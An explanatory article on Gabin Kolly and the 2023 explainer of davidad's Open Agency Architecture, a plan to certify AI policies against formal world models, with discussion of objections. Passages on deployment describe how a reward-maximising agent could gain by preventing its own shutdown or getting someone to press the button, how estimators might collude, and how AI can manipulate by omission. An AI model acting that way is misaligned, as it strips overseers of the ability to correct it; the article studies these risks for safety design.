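# Gabin Kolly and the 2023 explanation of davidad's Open Agency Architecture

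## Gabin Kolly, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and the plan they explained

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an essay by Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, was published on 19 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI safety. It explains the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), a proposal by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, for building a very powerful AI system and proving mathematically, before anyone uses it, that it will keep within agreed limits. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. In outline, AI systems close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would help write a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would train another AI inside the simulation and deploy it only once they had a proof that it avoids catastrophe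 there.

Kolly and Segerie contributed equally to the post. Davidad proofread it and wrote much of the annex, which they edited lightly. They thought the existing public explanations of the plan were insufficient, so they wrote their own based on conversations with him. In a later review of the post, Segerie recalled that when davidad first sent him his own write-up, he skimmed it for 15 minutes, did not really understand it and decided there was no way it would work. He changed his mind after looking at it for longer. The post therefore starts with a five-minute overview and uses stars to mark the most important parts of the detailed scheme.

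### Davidad's draft

According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad had co-invented a successful cryptocurrency and led a project at MIT on emulating a worm before turning to this plan. He published it on 20 December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In it, he asked how to build an AI that would help people "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time when other AI systems could cause a catastrophe. He called the text an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note that Safeguarded AI, his later research programme, had largely superseded it.

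His answer starts by separating three jobs that a single AI agent would normally do together: learning how the world works and what people want from it, using that knowledge to plan, and acting in real time. Davidad's example of such a separation was MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. He said MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4, a far more general system, at Go.

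Davidad did not offer OAA as a final solution to alignment. In the comments under the draft, he wrote that he would prefer AI systems people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but feared that nobody would work out how to build them before AGI arrived. OAA was a stopgap for that case. He did not object to the charge that his plan avoids the central problem, if that problem is defined as building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever.

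Kolly and Segerie name two assumptions behind the search for such an elaborate plan. The first is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or some variation of it, will not be enough to align large language models. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The second is that interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks to work out what they are doing, will not be able to reverse-engineer an arbitrary network, and that building an understandable model of the world piece by piece would be easier.

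They state both assumptions without arguing for them, though davidad gave a reason for something like the second. He accepted that a useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it. He thought this was tolerable for knowledge about the world, because people could keep the parts they understand, throw the rest away and still have enough to work with. He did not think this would work for the part of an AI that chooses actions, since the best play even in a simple world like Go can be far beyond human understanding. So he wanted to prove things about that part without needing to understand it.

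The first assumption seems slightly at odds with the plan, which needs language models near the level of AGI to do much of the writing even if nobody can align them. The plan tries not to require trust in these models. People would check the world model line by line, and the AI's suggestions during the search for a proof could change how long the search takes but not whether a finished proof is correct. It is unclear how much checking people can really do.

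### The debt to Drexler

Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the name "Open Agency" and many of the high-level ideas come from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. His *The Open Agency Model* starts from the older picture of a dangerous AI as one unified agent with its own goals. That agent makes plans that people may be unable to read and carries them out itself, so its makers may get only one chance to set the goals correctly.

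Drexler would divide the work by role. People give a goal as a prompt to several generative models, which return different plans. Other models criticise and compare these plans, people choose one with their help, and separate task-specific agents carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. People already build factories and develop drugs in roughly this way. Drexler stresses that any role could go to an arbitrarily capable model. Under this division, plans must pass between components in a readable form, and a flaw in one component is less likely to become a catastrophe.

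Davidad kept Drexler's separation of roles, and Kolly and Segerie compare the result to an international organisation. But Davidad added a requirement for a mathematical proof, whereas Drexler relies on diverse models, monitoring and repeated correction. Drexler also thought people could make catastrophic goals unachievable without a world-dominating AI agent, though this might require a difficult degree of human coordination. Davidad's draft has a top-level AI that may build planetary-scale infrastructure, which is much closer to the powerful single actor Drexler hoped to avoid. The case for accepting such an AI depends heavily on the proof.

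### The basic terms

Most of the plan can be explained with four terms. As an example, suppose a robot moves boxes around a warehouse where people also work.

A *formal world model* is a description of how the warehouse behaves, in a language precise enough for a computer to reason about. It lists the possible states (where the robot, the boxes and the people are), the actions open to the robot and the observations its sensors can return. One rule gives the observation each state produces, and a second gives the states that may follow an action, with their probabilities. In davidad's version, the second rule can give a range of probabilities when nobody knows the exact figure.

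A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. It takes the past observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. In OAA, as in most modern systems, the policy is a neural network, so people don't write it by hand and can't easily read it.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) produces the policy. The robot tries things, the training program rewards good outcomes such as a delivered box, and the network gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. This works well on average but gives no assurance about rare situations. For example, a robot may have learned to cut across a corner because nobody stood there during training.

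*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. A proof covers every run that the model allows, whereas a test covers only the runs that engineers tried. For the warehouse, the property might be that the robot's probability of hitting a person is below one in a million. The plan's *desiderata* are conditions of this kind, and a *certificate* is a proof that the policy meets them with at least a stated probability. Engineers already formally verify some software. Kolly and Segerie give two examples in their annex, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert.

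Alignment researchers have several explanations for why a capable AI might behave well in training and badly afterwards, including deliberate deception. Davidad saw a large advantage in proving that bad behaviour does not occur, because the proof would cover all of these possibilities without anyone having to know which one is correct.

The weakness is that the proof is only about the model. If the warehouse has a door that the model leaves out, the certificate doesn't cover anything that comes through it. Davidad had once made this objection himself against Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist with a similar programme for provably beneficial AI. By the time of the draft, he had come to think that good enough models were plausible, but probably only if they explicitly allowed for uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

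### EffiSciences

At the end of the essay, Kolly and Segerie credit EffiSciences with helping to make it possible through "field building efforts", meaning work to bring new people into AI safety. EffiSciences is a French non-profit that began in January 2022 and also worked on biological risks and climate change. In a 2023 review of a year of its AI safety work, Dana, Segerie and Berthet counted about 20 volunteers and four employees.

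Its most successful programme was ML4Good, a ten-day bootcamp in which students learned to build a language model's basic architecture from scratch and spent their evenings on AI safety. Dana and colleagues described 16 of the 36 participants in two French camps as highly involved in the field afterwards. The group also organised accredited university courses, hackathons and talks, including one by davidad for senior academic researchers, and reached about 700 students in total. These figures come from the organisers, whose estimates of how many careers they changed depend on their judgement of what people would otherwise have done.

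Segerie's website lists a past post as Head of AI at EffiSciences and a current one as executive director of CeSIA, a Paris centre for AI safety whose work began with the same bootcamps. Siméon Campos, whose comments the essay acknowledges, co-founded EffiSciences, according to the Foresight Institute's *2024 Fellow Simeon Campos*. Kolly's only recorded link to the group is the shared credit line. There appears to be no EffiSciences text under Kolly's name, and nothing shows that Kolly held a position there.

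### Kolly's comments on AGI

Apart from the explainer, Kolly has written little in public about AI. The LessWrong account Gabin shows one post, the explainer, and one comment beneath it on how detailed the simulation would have to be. An account also called Gabin has nine comments on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Its bio closely fits Kolly, describing a mathematics student in Bonn who is interested in trying AI safety and would love some guidance. The profile gives no dates for the comments, but the request for guidance suggests that at least the bio is older than the explainer.

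The most substantial comments are about whether it would be better if nobody ever built AGI. Gabin thought never building it would be catastrophically bad. Without AGI, which Gabin defined broadly enough to include strong enhancement of human minds, people could still make biological weapons, nuclear weapons and others not yet invented. Gabin thought humanity would then have a rather small chance of surviving 300 years and an extremely small chance of surviving 1,000. It would never spread through the galaxy, and almost all the people who might have lived would never exist.

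Kolly gave no yearly risk, but even a modest one produces odds like these. At a constant 1% a year, humanity has about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000. The argument depends heavily on the risk staying constant. Another commenter suggested that institutions might keep such weapons out of use. Kolly replied that institutions had failed with nuclear weapons, which are far easier to control than biological ones, and that it gets easier each year for a small group of clever people to destroy humanity. The nuclear example is debatable because, although the weapons have spread, nobody has used one in war since 1945. Kolly also put the chance that the world becomes less stable at 30% or more, which by itself is far from near-certain extinction.

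Even so, Kolly would have stopped AGI research for 30 years, if that were possible, so that alignment research could perhaps catch up. This is consistent, but at the same illustrative risk of 1% a year, a 30-year pause carries a total risk of about 26%. The pause makes sense only if the extra research would reduce the danger from AGI by more than that.

A further comment considers the possibility that someone builds AGI in order to torture people. Kolly guessed that this would be as hard as building a benevolent AGI, because either builder has to make the system do what they want. Kolly also thought malevolent people would probably be less careful, so good outcomes were still likelier and the expected value was positive. Kolly worried more about an AI that is almost aligned, because it might keep people alive and conscious in a terrible condition, while one that ignores human values altogether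 might just kill everyone. Kolly wrote that building AGI could have negative expected value if the terrible condition is likelier than full success, but left open whether it is.

### The thesis on Fraïssé limits

On 23 April 2023, four days after the explainer appeared, Kolly (2023) introduced a master's thesis project on the chat forum of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The thesis was on model theory, the branch of logic that studies mathematical structures through the formal languages that describe them. Kolly expected to work on it part time for 12 months. The thesis, from the University of Bonn, is dated 8 April 2025.

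Its subject is the Fraïssé limit. The Fraïssé limit of a suitable class of finite structures, such as all finite graphs (points, some of them joined by lines), is a single countable structure that contains a copy of every member of the class. It is also so uniform that any exact match between two of its finite parts extends to a symmetry of the whole.

Kolly (2025), in *Formalization of Fraïssé limits in Lean*, proved that Fraïssé limits exist and that each class has essentially only one. Both proofs use the back-and-forth method, which Kolly also formalised. The method starts with a match between small parts of two structures and extends it by adding the next element from each structure in turn, until it covers both. Kolly also proved in Lean that any countable graph with a certain extension property is the limit of the finite graphs. Kolly proved on paper that such a graph exists, and left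 the Lean proof to another contributor who had already planned it.

The back-and-forth method and the uniqueness proof entered Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, with help from Aaron Anderson, who had written the library's definitions of Fraïssé classes and limits. Kolly listed the existence proof and the result on graphs as additions still awaiting review.

All of this was standard textbook material, but formalising it still took a great deal of explicit detail. At one point Kolly had two structures that were provably equal but defined differently, and Lean returned an error when Kolly tried to compose a map into one with a map out of the other. Kolly had to write a separate function to connect them. OAA would need far more formalisation than this, on subjects that have no agreed definitions.

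Kolly was nonetheless hopeful about proof assistants. Some modern proofs are so long that few mathematicians can grasp them whole, and a computer check gives better assurance that they are correct. Kolly wrote that using the software was still harder than doing mathematics the ordinary way, but that this might change. Kolly also thought proof assistants were well suited to training AI to do mathematics, and cited Google DeepMind's silver-medal-standard result on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

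## How the post describes the plan, from world model to deployment

Kolly and Segerie divide the plan into four steps: understand the problem, devise a plan, examine the solution and carry it out. They compare this to chess, where a player has to learn the rules before looking for a good strategy.

### Writing the world model and the desiderata

An agenda-setting system, a kind of recommender, suggests which physical phenomenon to add to the model next and which desideratum to formalise. It also helps stakeholders choose a pivotal process, the large intervention meant to end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie's examples are nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot.

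Language models close to AGI, called "modelers", then draft the world model piece by piece, while people guide them and check each line. Kolly and Segerie imagine the world model as a combination of Google Earth and two video games, GTA 4 and Kerbal Space Program. They expect it to be closer to a collection of models than a single one, because many sciences have competing theories.

The model has many scales, but a given simulation needs only some of them. For example, if a robot is in a room doing a chemistry experiment, the model has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Without the experiment, it can usually leave out the microscopic level. In a comment under Kolly and Segerie's post, Kolly guessed that davidad would want a fine model of chemistry and physics and a coarser one of economics and politics, with no need to simulate millions of people. Kolly called this guess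 very simplified and probably wrong.

Davidad wanted the human work to be more like code review than writing the model. He accepted that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. But he pointed to Google's codebase, where he said at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines, and he hoped that the best formal descriptions would be very compact. He also warned that reading a language model's account of the formal text is no substitute for understanding the text itself. The comparison with Google seems a bit generous, since Google also finds many mistakes by running its code, whereas a mistake in the world model might only show up after deployment.

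Other language models, called elicitors, help stakeholders write their desiderata in the language of the world model. Most of these are prohibitions, such as not increasing anyone's probability of dying, and davidad hoped to express many of them as bans on violating Markov blankets, the boundaries between people and their surroundings. A few describe the pivotal process, because an AI given only prohibitions could satisfy them by doing nothing.

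Both kinds of language model also look for mistakes. In davidad's draft, some modellers search for sequences of events that the current world model allows but people would find very surprising, because these may reveal an error in the physics. Some elicitors search for sequences that satisfy every desideratum but people would strongly disapprove of, because these may reveal a missing prohibition.

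Version-control software similar to Git records each edit, who has approved it, where reviewers defer to each other and where they have agreed to disagree. The desiderata need their own version-control system, because a change to the world model can break them. Suppose the model first treats a person as a single object, and a desideratum forbids damaging that object. If the modellers later add organs, someone has to decide what counts as damage to an organ and rewrite the desideratum. Kolly thought the formal models probably shouldn't be public, and acknowledged that this would make it harder to involve researchers from many countries.

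### The formal types

The post's annex explains in ordinary language what kind of mathematical object each part of the plan is. The table gives the same objects in standard notation. An arrow points from a function's input to its output, and a star means a finite sequence of any length. *S*, *A* and *O* are the sets of possible states, actions and observations.

| Object | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
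| Observation function | What the sensors return in each state | *S* → *O* |
| Transition model | Which probability distributions over the next state are possible after an action | *S* × *A* → PcΔ(*S*) |
| Trajectory | A sequence of states and actions | (*S* × *A*)\* |
| Desideratum | How well a trajectory meets one condition | (*S* × *A*)\* → (−∞, 0] |
| Value | A score for each desideratum | Desiderata → real numbers |
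| Policy | Probabilities for the next action, given past actions and observations | (*A* × *O*)\* → Δ(*A*) |
| Certificate | A proof that the policy respects the desiderata with a probability in a stated interval | A proof about the policy and the world model |

The observation function and the transition model make up the formal world model. Δ(*A*) means the ordinary probability distributions over actions, and PcΔ(*S*) is davidad's notation for convex sets of distributions over states. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. For example, if the set includes a 10% chance and a 30% chance that a door opens, it also includes a 20% chance.

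The policy needs the whole history because one observation shows only part of the state. A warehouse robot that has just seen someone enter an aisle should still slow down there after its camera turns away. The policy uses ordinary probabilities, and only the world model uses sets of them.

The range (−∞, 0] for desiderata comes from davidad's draft, in which 0 means a trajectory fully meets the condition and lower numbers mean worse violations. Kolly and Segerie describe a desideratum more simply, as a function that picks out the desirable trajectories. They found it a little weird for value to be a function that scores other functions, and davidad agreed that a list of pairs, each with a desideratum and its score, would be more natural.

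Davidad added that while the AI is building planetary-scale infrastructure, the desiderata would count only the difference that the AI's own actions make. Otherwise, the AI would also be scored on harms that would have happened without it.

### Why the plan uses infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian model gives every possibility a probability. If scientists have three theories of how a material behaves, the model needs a weight for each, even when nobody has a good basis for choosing the weights. Infra-Bayesianism allows the model to keep all three and score a policy by whichever theory gives the worst result. If *K* is the set of distributions and *f* measures how well things go, the policy's score is the minimum expected value of *f* over the distributions in *K*.

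Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for reinforcement learning in cases where the true distribution may not be among those the agent considers, according to the entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics reference. Davidad mostly needed only the theory's simpler core, sets of ordinary distributions, which statisticians call credal sets. He rejected a more ambitious extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent reasons about itself as part of the physical world. He thought policies built on it would fail conservative safety tests. OAA instead draws a fixed line between the agent and its surroundings.

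As a much simplified illustration of the plan, suppose developers have three world models and two policies, and they calculate the probability that each policy stays safe in each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Policy A | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Policy B | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.98 | 0.987 | 0.98 |

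A Bayesian who trusted the weights would choose policy A because its average is higher. But if the certificate has to show at least 0.97 in every model, only policy B passes. The worst case doesn't depend on model 3's weight of 0.02, so nobody has to defend that number. Adding mixtures of the three models wouldn't change the result, since a policy can't do worse in a mixture than in the worst model it contains.

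The real calculation would be harder because the uncertainty applies to every transition. The worst case could involve one theory at one moment and another at the next, so it could be worse than the outcome under any single theory.

Kolly and Segerie give an example from finance. Analysts can model prices with the Black-Scholes formula, a standard way of pricing options, but they know that a rare crisis could make it fail and can't say how likely that is. Infra-Bayesianism lets them include the crisis without inventing a probability. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that it doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of.

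It also leaves developers to decide which models belong in the set. Suppose they added a fourth model in which policy B has a 0.95 chance of staying safe. Neither policy would then pass, and the developers would have to find a better policy, lower the threshold or show that the fourth model is wrong. A wider set is more likely to include an accurate model of the real world, but it may also rule out every useful policy.

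### Why the plan uses category theory

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them and how these maps combine. Kolly and Segerie wanted to use it to join theories that describe the world at different scales of space and time, and to express infra-Bayesianism in the same framework.

This is difficult because scientists use many different kinds of model. Some describe continuous change with differential equations, some add random noise, and others describe jumps between separate states. Davidad hoped to combine at least seven of these formalisms into one. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, davidad and Lynch (June 2023) gave the example of a hydraulic machine, which needs both the physics of rigid bodies and the physics of fluids. They wanted separate definitions for different classes of system, with exact translations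 between them, and did not expect a single definition to cover everything. The translations would let someone convert a smooth system into a more general form and then connect it to one that jumps.

The framework also has to treat time consistently. If a model predicts two hours ahead and then three more, the result should be compatible with predicting five hours ahead at once. It must handle systems that depend on something outside them, too, such as a circuit whose terminals connect to other equipment.

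Davidad and Lynch thought such a framework would be useful for giving each model an exact meaning, against which people could check faster approximations, but would not make the equations much easier to solve. They noted that a computer program is currently often the only definition of the best model of something, and that 100,000 lines of mathematically unclear Python code are hard to trust. A certificate needs this exact meaning because otherwise it isn't clear what the proof is about. This is also why Kolly and Segerie thought the plan almost ruled out Python and would probably need a new programming language.

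Models are harder to join when they contain sets of probabilities. Davidad called convex sets of distributions the canonical way to combine chance with uncertainty that has no probability. But Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, pointed out that a fairly popular approach of this type is not fully compositional, because the order of the steps can matter. For example, one part of a model might toss a fair coin while another produces heads or tails by a process nobody understands. If the unknown part comes after the toss, its result may depend on the coin, so the two could match every time. If it comes before the toss, they match exactly half the time. A world model assembled from thousands of parts would need a rule for such cases.

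### Training, proving and bargaining

Once the world model and the desiderata are written, developers can search for a policy. Language models called generators produce rough strategies, which developers use to initialise a neural network. They then train the network with RL inside the world model, using a reward that combines the desiderata. Kolly and Segerie suggest an algorithm like MuZero for this.

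In davidad's draft, a verified simulator makes training deliberately pessimistic by searching for cases where the current policy could go wrong and feeding them back to the RL algorithm. It uses branch and bound, a method that divides the possible cases into groups and calculates a guaranteed limit on how bad each group can be. For example, suppose the chance of a collision must stay below 3% wherever the robot starts. If the guaranteed limit for the left half of the warehouse is 1%, that half needs no further checking. If the limit for the right half is 8%, the robot may still be safe there, because limits on large groups are often higher than the true worst case. The algorithm then splits the right half and might get limits of 2% and 2.5%, which would complete the proof.

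An AI system can suggest which group to split next, since a bad suggestion only wastes time. The annex proposes a way to train such a system. Researchers would record the choices existing solvers make using hand-written rules, fine-tune a language model to imitate those choices, and then reward the model when the solver succeeds.

Once a policy performs well enough, model checking produces the certificate. The checker works with the entire neural network, not only the parts people can interpret. People would not need to follow the proof, which might be enormous, but davidad wanted them to understand the program that verifies it, and wanted that program to be formally verified too.

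Developers would produce several policies this way, each trained with different weights on the desiderata, because stakeholders want different things. A bargaining solver would calculate each stakeholder's gain from each policy and choose one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Many policies can meet this condition, so the solver needs a further rule. The AI Objectives Institute's *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an open agency* (May 2023) suggested Nash bargaining, which chooses the option with the largest product of the stakeholders' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree.

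Suppose there are two stakeholders and two policies, and each policy gives a different stakeholder a gain of 10 and the other nothing. The product of their gains is 0 under both policies. A fair coin toss between the policies gives each stakeholder an expected gain of 5, for a product of 25, so the solver would choose the toss. Davidad's draft allows such lotteries and takes the random numbers from a source that anyone can verify, so nobody can rig the draw.

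It is not entirely clear how the bargain and the certificate fit together. Kolly and Segerie write that the desiderata will conflict most of the time, but also that the certificate should cover all of them. A policy can't fully satisfy two contradictory conditions. In his draft, davidad describes the proof as being about "safety desiderata", so perhaps the basic prohibitions would be fixed requirements and the stakeholders would bargain over the rest.

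### Examining the result

The stakeholders now have a policy, its certificate and the result of the bargain. Before deployment, researchers examine the policy with methods from other approaches to AI safety, such as interpretability tools or red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. According to Kolly and Segerie, interpretability may not be essential for preventing an existential catastrophe if the model checking works, but davidad expected at least one stakeholder to want some.

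These tests seem more useful than that suggests because, unlike the certificate, they could also reveal mistakes in the desiderata or gaps in the world model, such as the missing warehouse door.

Davidad's draft adds a formal review. Stakeholders receive reports on what is likely to happen with and without the policy, then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote. The comparison matters because waiting is also risky if other developers are close to building dangerous AI.

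### Deployment

The policy that passes review works at a high level and delegates most of the physical and detailed work. Kolly and Segerie describe it as almost an AGI. It writes reward specifications for narrow agents, which train in simulators that cover a small part of the world model at higher resolution. A narrow agent might write code, move an object with a robot arm or talk to a patient.

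Separate modules combine data from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the state of the world, which the narrow agents then receive. This may reduce performance, but it makes the system more robust. In davidad's version, many estimators run in parallel, which makes it harder for them to collude on a false estimate. The high-level policy mostly doesn't need sensors, since it gets reports on whether the narrow agents have achieved their goals.

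Kolly and Segerie don't mention a separate certificate for each narrow agent at this step, so the proof about the high-level policy would have to account for whatever the agents it trains might do, including mistakes caused by imperfect training. Kolly and Segerie suggest extra limits that might help, such as confining an agent to one physical area or one level of abstraction, or requiring several policies to agree before anything happens, as with the triple-redundant computers in aircraft.

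The most important limit is on time. In time-bounded RL, the reward turns negative after a deadline unless the agent has shut down. For example, an agent might earn 1 point per step for 60 steps and lose 10 points for every step after that. It would end with 60 points if it stopped on time, but only 10 if it ran five steps over. An agent that has learned to maximise its reward will therefore stop at step 60.

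When stopping is uncertain, the penalty has to be large enough to make the agent careful. Suppose each of the 60 steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, and missing the deadline brings a single penalty of 6,000 points. An agent that misses it with probability *q* can expect at most 60 − 6,000*q* points. An agent that always stops on time gets at least 0, so the best policy misses the deadline at most 1% of the time. This assumes that some policy can stop with certainty and that training finds the best policy.

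Davidad described the method as a way to build "a shutdown timer" but not a shutdown button. In the example with 60 steps, the agent loses 40 points if an operator switches it off at step 20, so it does better if it prevents this. Developers could try to compensate the agent for being switched off, but if they gave it too many points, it would do better by getting someone to press the button. A timer avoids this problem because the deadline comes at a fixed time whatever anyone does, but it doesn't make the agent accept correction before then.

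Kolly and Segerie suggest a time limit of about a week for the high-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. Davidad's draft, four months earlier, allowed the founding coalition to give the top-level policy some number of decades. Stakeholders would have regular chances to change course with a limit of a week, but with a limit of decades, an error in the desiderata could do lasting damage before the timer ran out.

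Kolly's comment describes what would happen after the short version. Once the agent has stopped affecting the world, the stakeholders judge whether its impact was good. If it wasn't, they can train another agent, change the desiderata or improve the world model. The post also includes an option to revert by deleting the high-level policy and repeating the first three steps. Kolly and Segerie intended this for bugs, not misalignment. Reverting can't undo what the policy has already done.

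## The four assumptions behind the plan and the objections to them

The plan depends on four hypotheses: that scientists can model the world well enough, that a list of prohibitions can keep people safe, that a computer can prove an AI will obey the list, and that training can produce agents that stop on time. If any of them is false, the plan probably fails. In a forum comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad said he thought OAA was about 30% likely to work in time. He could still have thought each hypothesis was probably true. If the four were independent and equally likely, and nothing else could go wrong, each would need a probability of about 74%, since 0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30.

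### Scientific sufficiency

The first hypothesis is that people can build a world model precise enough that an AI behaving well in the model will also behave well in reality. With infra-Bayesianism, the model can use a set of theories, at least one of which has to be close to the truth. The model also has to run with little compute, because developers will train an AI on it.

Davidad agreed that this would be one of the largest science projects in history, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost several billion dollars. To make such a model seem more feasible, Kolly and Segerie point out that people have already made Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, and they expect sufficiently capable AI to write such games quickly. They think extracting the science from 2 million papers, just a handful of them crucial, would be only a bit harder. The comparison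 with games seems weak, since a game's designers decide what happens in it, while a world model can be wrong about the real world.

The first difficulty is making the model complete enough. Kolly and Segerie think it needs to cover only quantum chemistry and the levels above it, and can leave out advanced physics because an AI that passes the model check will be too cautious to interfere with experiments at CERN. They accept that nobody can simulate a whole room molecule by molecule, and they don't know how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model must include.

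A commenter with years of experience in quantum-chemistry simulation objected to the word "only". Such simulations can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor. Calculating the quantum motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take several days on hundreds of processor cores, and a room of 50 cubic metres contains about 5 × 10²⁸ such cubes. The commenter also worried that a superintelligent AI might design nanomachines that depend on small forces the usual approximations miss.

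Work on nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, illustrates the difficulty. Quantum Frontiers' *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (2026) describes a 2017 proposal to study the enzyme's mechanism with quantum computers. The test problem was to calculate only one number, the lowest energy of a simplified 54-orbital model of one metal cluster in the enzyme, to within 1 kilocalorie per mole.

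One reply in the comments was that the world model would be a very coarse projection of the world, not a full simulation. A coarse model can still be safe if it includes pessimistic assumptions about what it leaves out. For example, if nobody knows whether a new coating ignites at 200°C or 400°C, the model can allow the whole range, and the AI has to keep the coating below 200°C. The AI can therefore do less with unfamiliar chemistry. This limit affects the choice of pivotal process, because nanobots would need the chemistry that is hardest to model, while a persuasive chatbot would need a good model of people.

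The quantum chemist did not think the objection ruled out the whole plan. The AI could write recipes for experiments and predict their effects, and people could then test the recipes in isolated laboratories. Ordinary laboratory precautions would replace some of the protection the proof was meant to provide.

The second difficulty is formalisation, since most scientific knowledge is not in a form that a computer can run. The post's annex suggests starting with a large collection of existing formal models. A language model would describe each one in ordinary language, and researchers would then train the language model on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to turn descriptions into formal models.

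AI has since become much better at formalising mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) described the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Kolly had written in the thesis that the original proofs of both theorems were nearly beyond any one person's grasp.

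These results make the writing part of davidad's cost estimate more plausible than it was in 2023. They provide much less evidence about whether a world model would be accurate. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A reader who checks that short statement and trusts the proof checker doesn't need to read the rest of the proof. A world model has no such short statement, because every law and measurement in it is an assumption of the proof. If the model gives the wrong rate at which a gas spreads through a building, a computer can produce a valid proof that a dangerous policy is safe, and only observation and experiment can find the mistake.

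The third difficulty is infra-Bayesianism. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, so it was unclear how to train an AI on one or whether the computation was feasible. They also report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's inventors, said only three people in the world fully understood her series of posts on it. That would be a serious problem for a project that needs many experts to check the model. Kolly and Segerie hoped for software that would do for infra-Bayesianism what AlgebraicJulia tries to do for category theory, which is to make it usable by people who aren't mathematicians.

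Kolly and Segerie proposed a toy infra-Bayesian version of the video game Super Mario as a first test. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what this could mean, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Kolly and Segerie were probably right that researchers should settle this problem and the choice of mathematical framework before investing heavily in the rest.

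### Deontic sufficiency

The second hypothesis is deontic, meaning that it concerns what is required, permitted or forbidden. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of desiderata adequate to stop the AI from doing anything unacceptable. Finding such a set is easier than outer alignment, which means giving an AI an objective that fully matches what people want. Davidad was optimistic about finding desiderata that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution.

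His example was that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The example also shows a drawback of simple rules, since this one would forbid most rock concerts. Sound level is also a single quantity that a cheap meter can measure, and there is no such quantity for harm to people.

Davidad hoped that Markov blankets would help to fill this gap. A set of variables is a Markov blanket around a system if, once their values are known, the outside world gives no further information about the inside:

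P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

For a person, the blanket might roughly correspond to the skin and senses. A knife or a virus crosses it from outside, so a ban on violating blankets could cover violence and pandemics. Cancer develops inside the blanket, and davidad thought OAA probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer because treatment would conflict with preserving the blanket.

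The equation does not specify which boundary crossings are harmful. Food, vaccines and conversation all affect what happens inside a person, and food can contain poison. A usable desideratum would need to distinguish these cases, perhaps by including consent, which is much harder to formalise than a physical boundary.

Kolly's signed comment gives a similar account of the goal. As Kolly understood davidad, the main requirement is that the agent is "locally nice". It should not hurt people, whether with weapons, by removing the oxygen or by increasing radiation, so the model needs to cover physics and chemistry in finer detail than economics. Kolly added that the agent might be allowed to hurt someone if it had good reasons, for example if that person was about to hurt someone else. This exception would make modelling harder, because the agent would have to predict what people will do.

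Kolly also qualified the view that the formal models should stay private, suggesting that publishing them might be acceptable if training an AI in the simulation were too expensive for any other group. Kolly didn't know whether the whole approach was reasonable, and expected to remain "a bit skeptical" until there was a mathematical model of human boundaries or a very convincing prototype.

Strict prohibitions could also leave the AI unable to act, which davidad considered the most likely failure. He thought some valuable tasks could avoid this problem, such as having robots install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, while speaking to people only from a highly structured script. He acknowledged that such tasks might not be enough to end the acute risk period.

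Wei Dai, a commenter on the same forum, asked how the AI could achieve anything without interfering with human decisions. Almost every action has small effects that spread unpredictably, so the rules must permit some influence on people but forbid propaganda. Dai did not see how davidad's proposed limits would separate acceptable influence from propaganda. Joe Collman, another commenter, pointed out that an AI can manipulate people by leaving information out, which a penalty on complicated messages might miss. Collman also doubted that avoiding every catastrophe named in a specification would be enough, because many ways of doing so could still be highly undesirable.

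These objections are strongest when the AI has a lot of power. A short list of prohibitions may be enough for a solar-panel robot. Kolly and Segerie themselves thought it could be risky to rely on a partial solution for decades while the AI carried out a pivotal process.

### Model-checking feasibility

The third hypothesis is that a computer can prove limits on how badly a policy might violate the desiderata. In davidad's original wording, this must also happen soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to benefit from switching to the plan.

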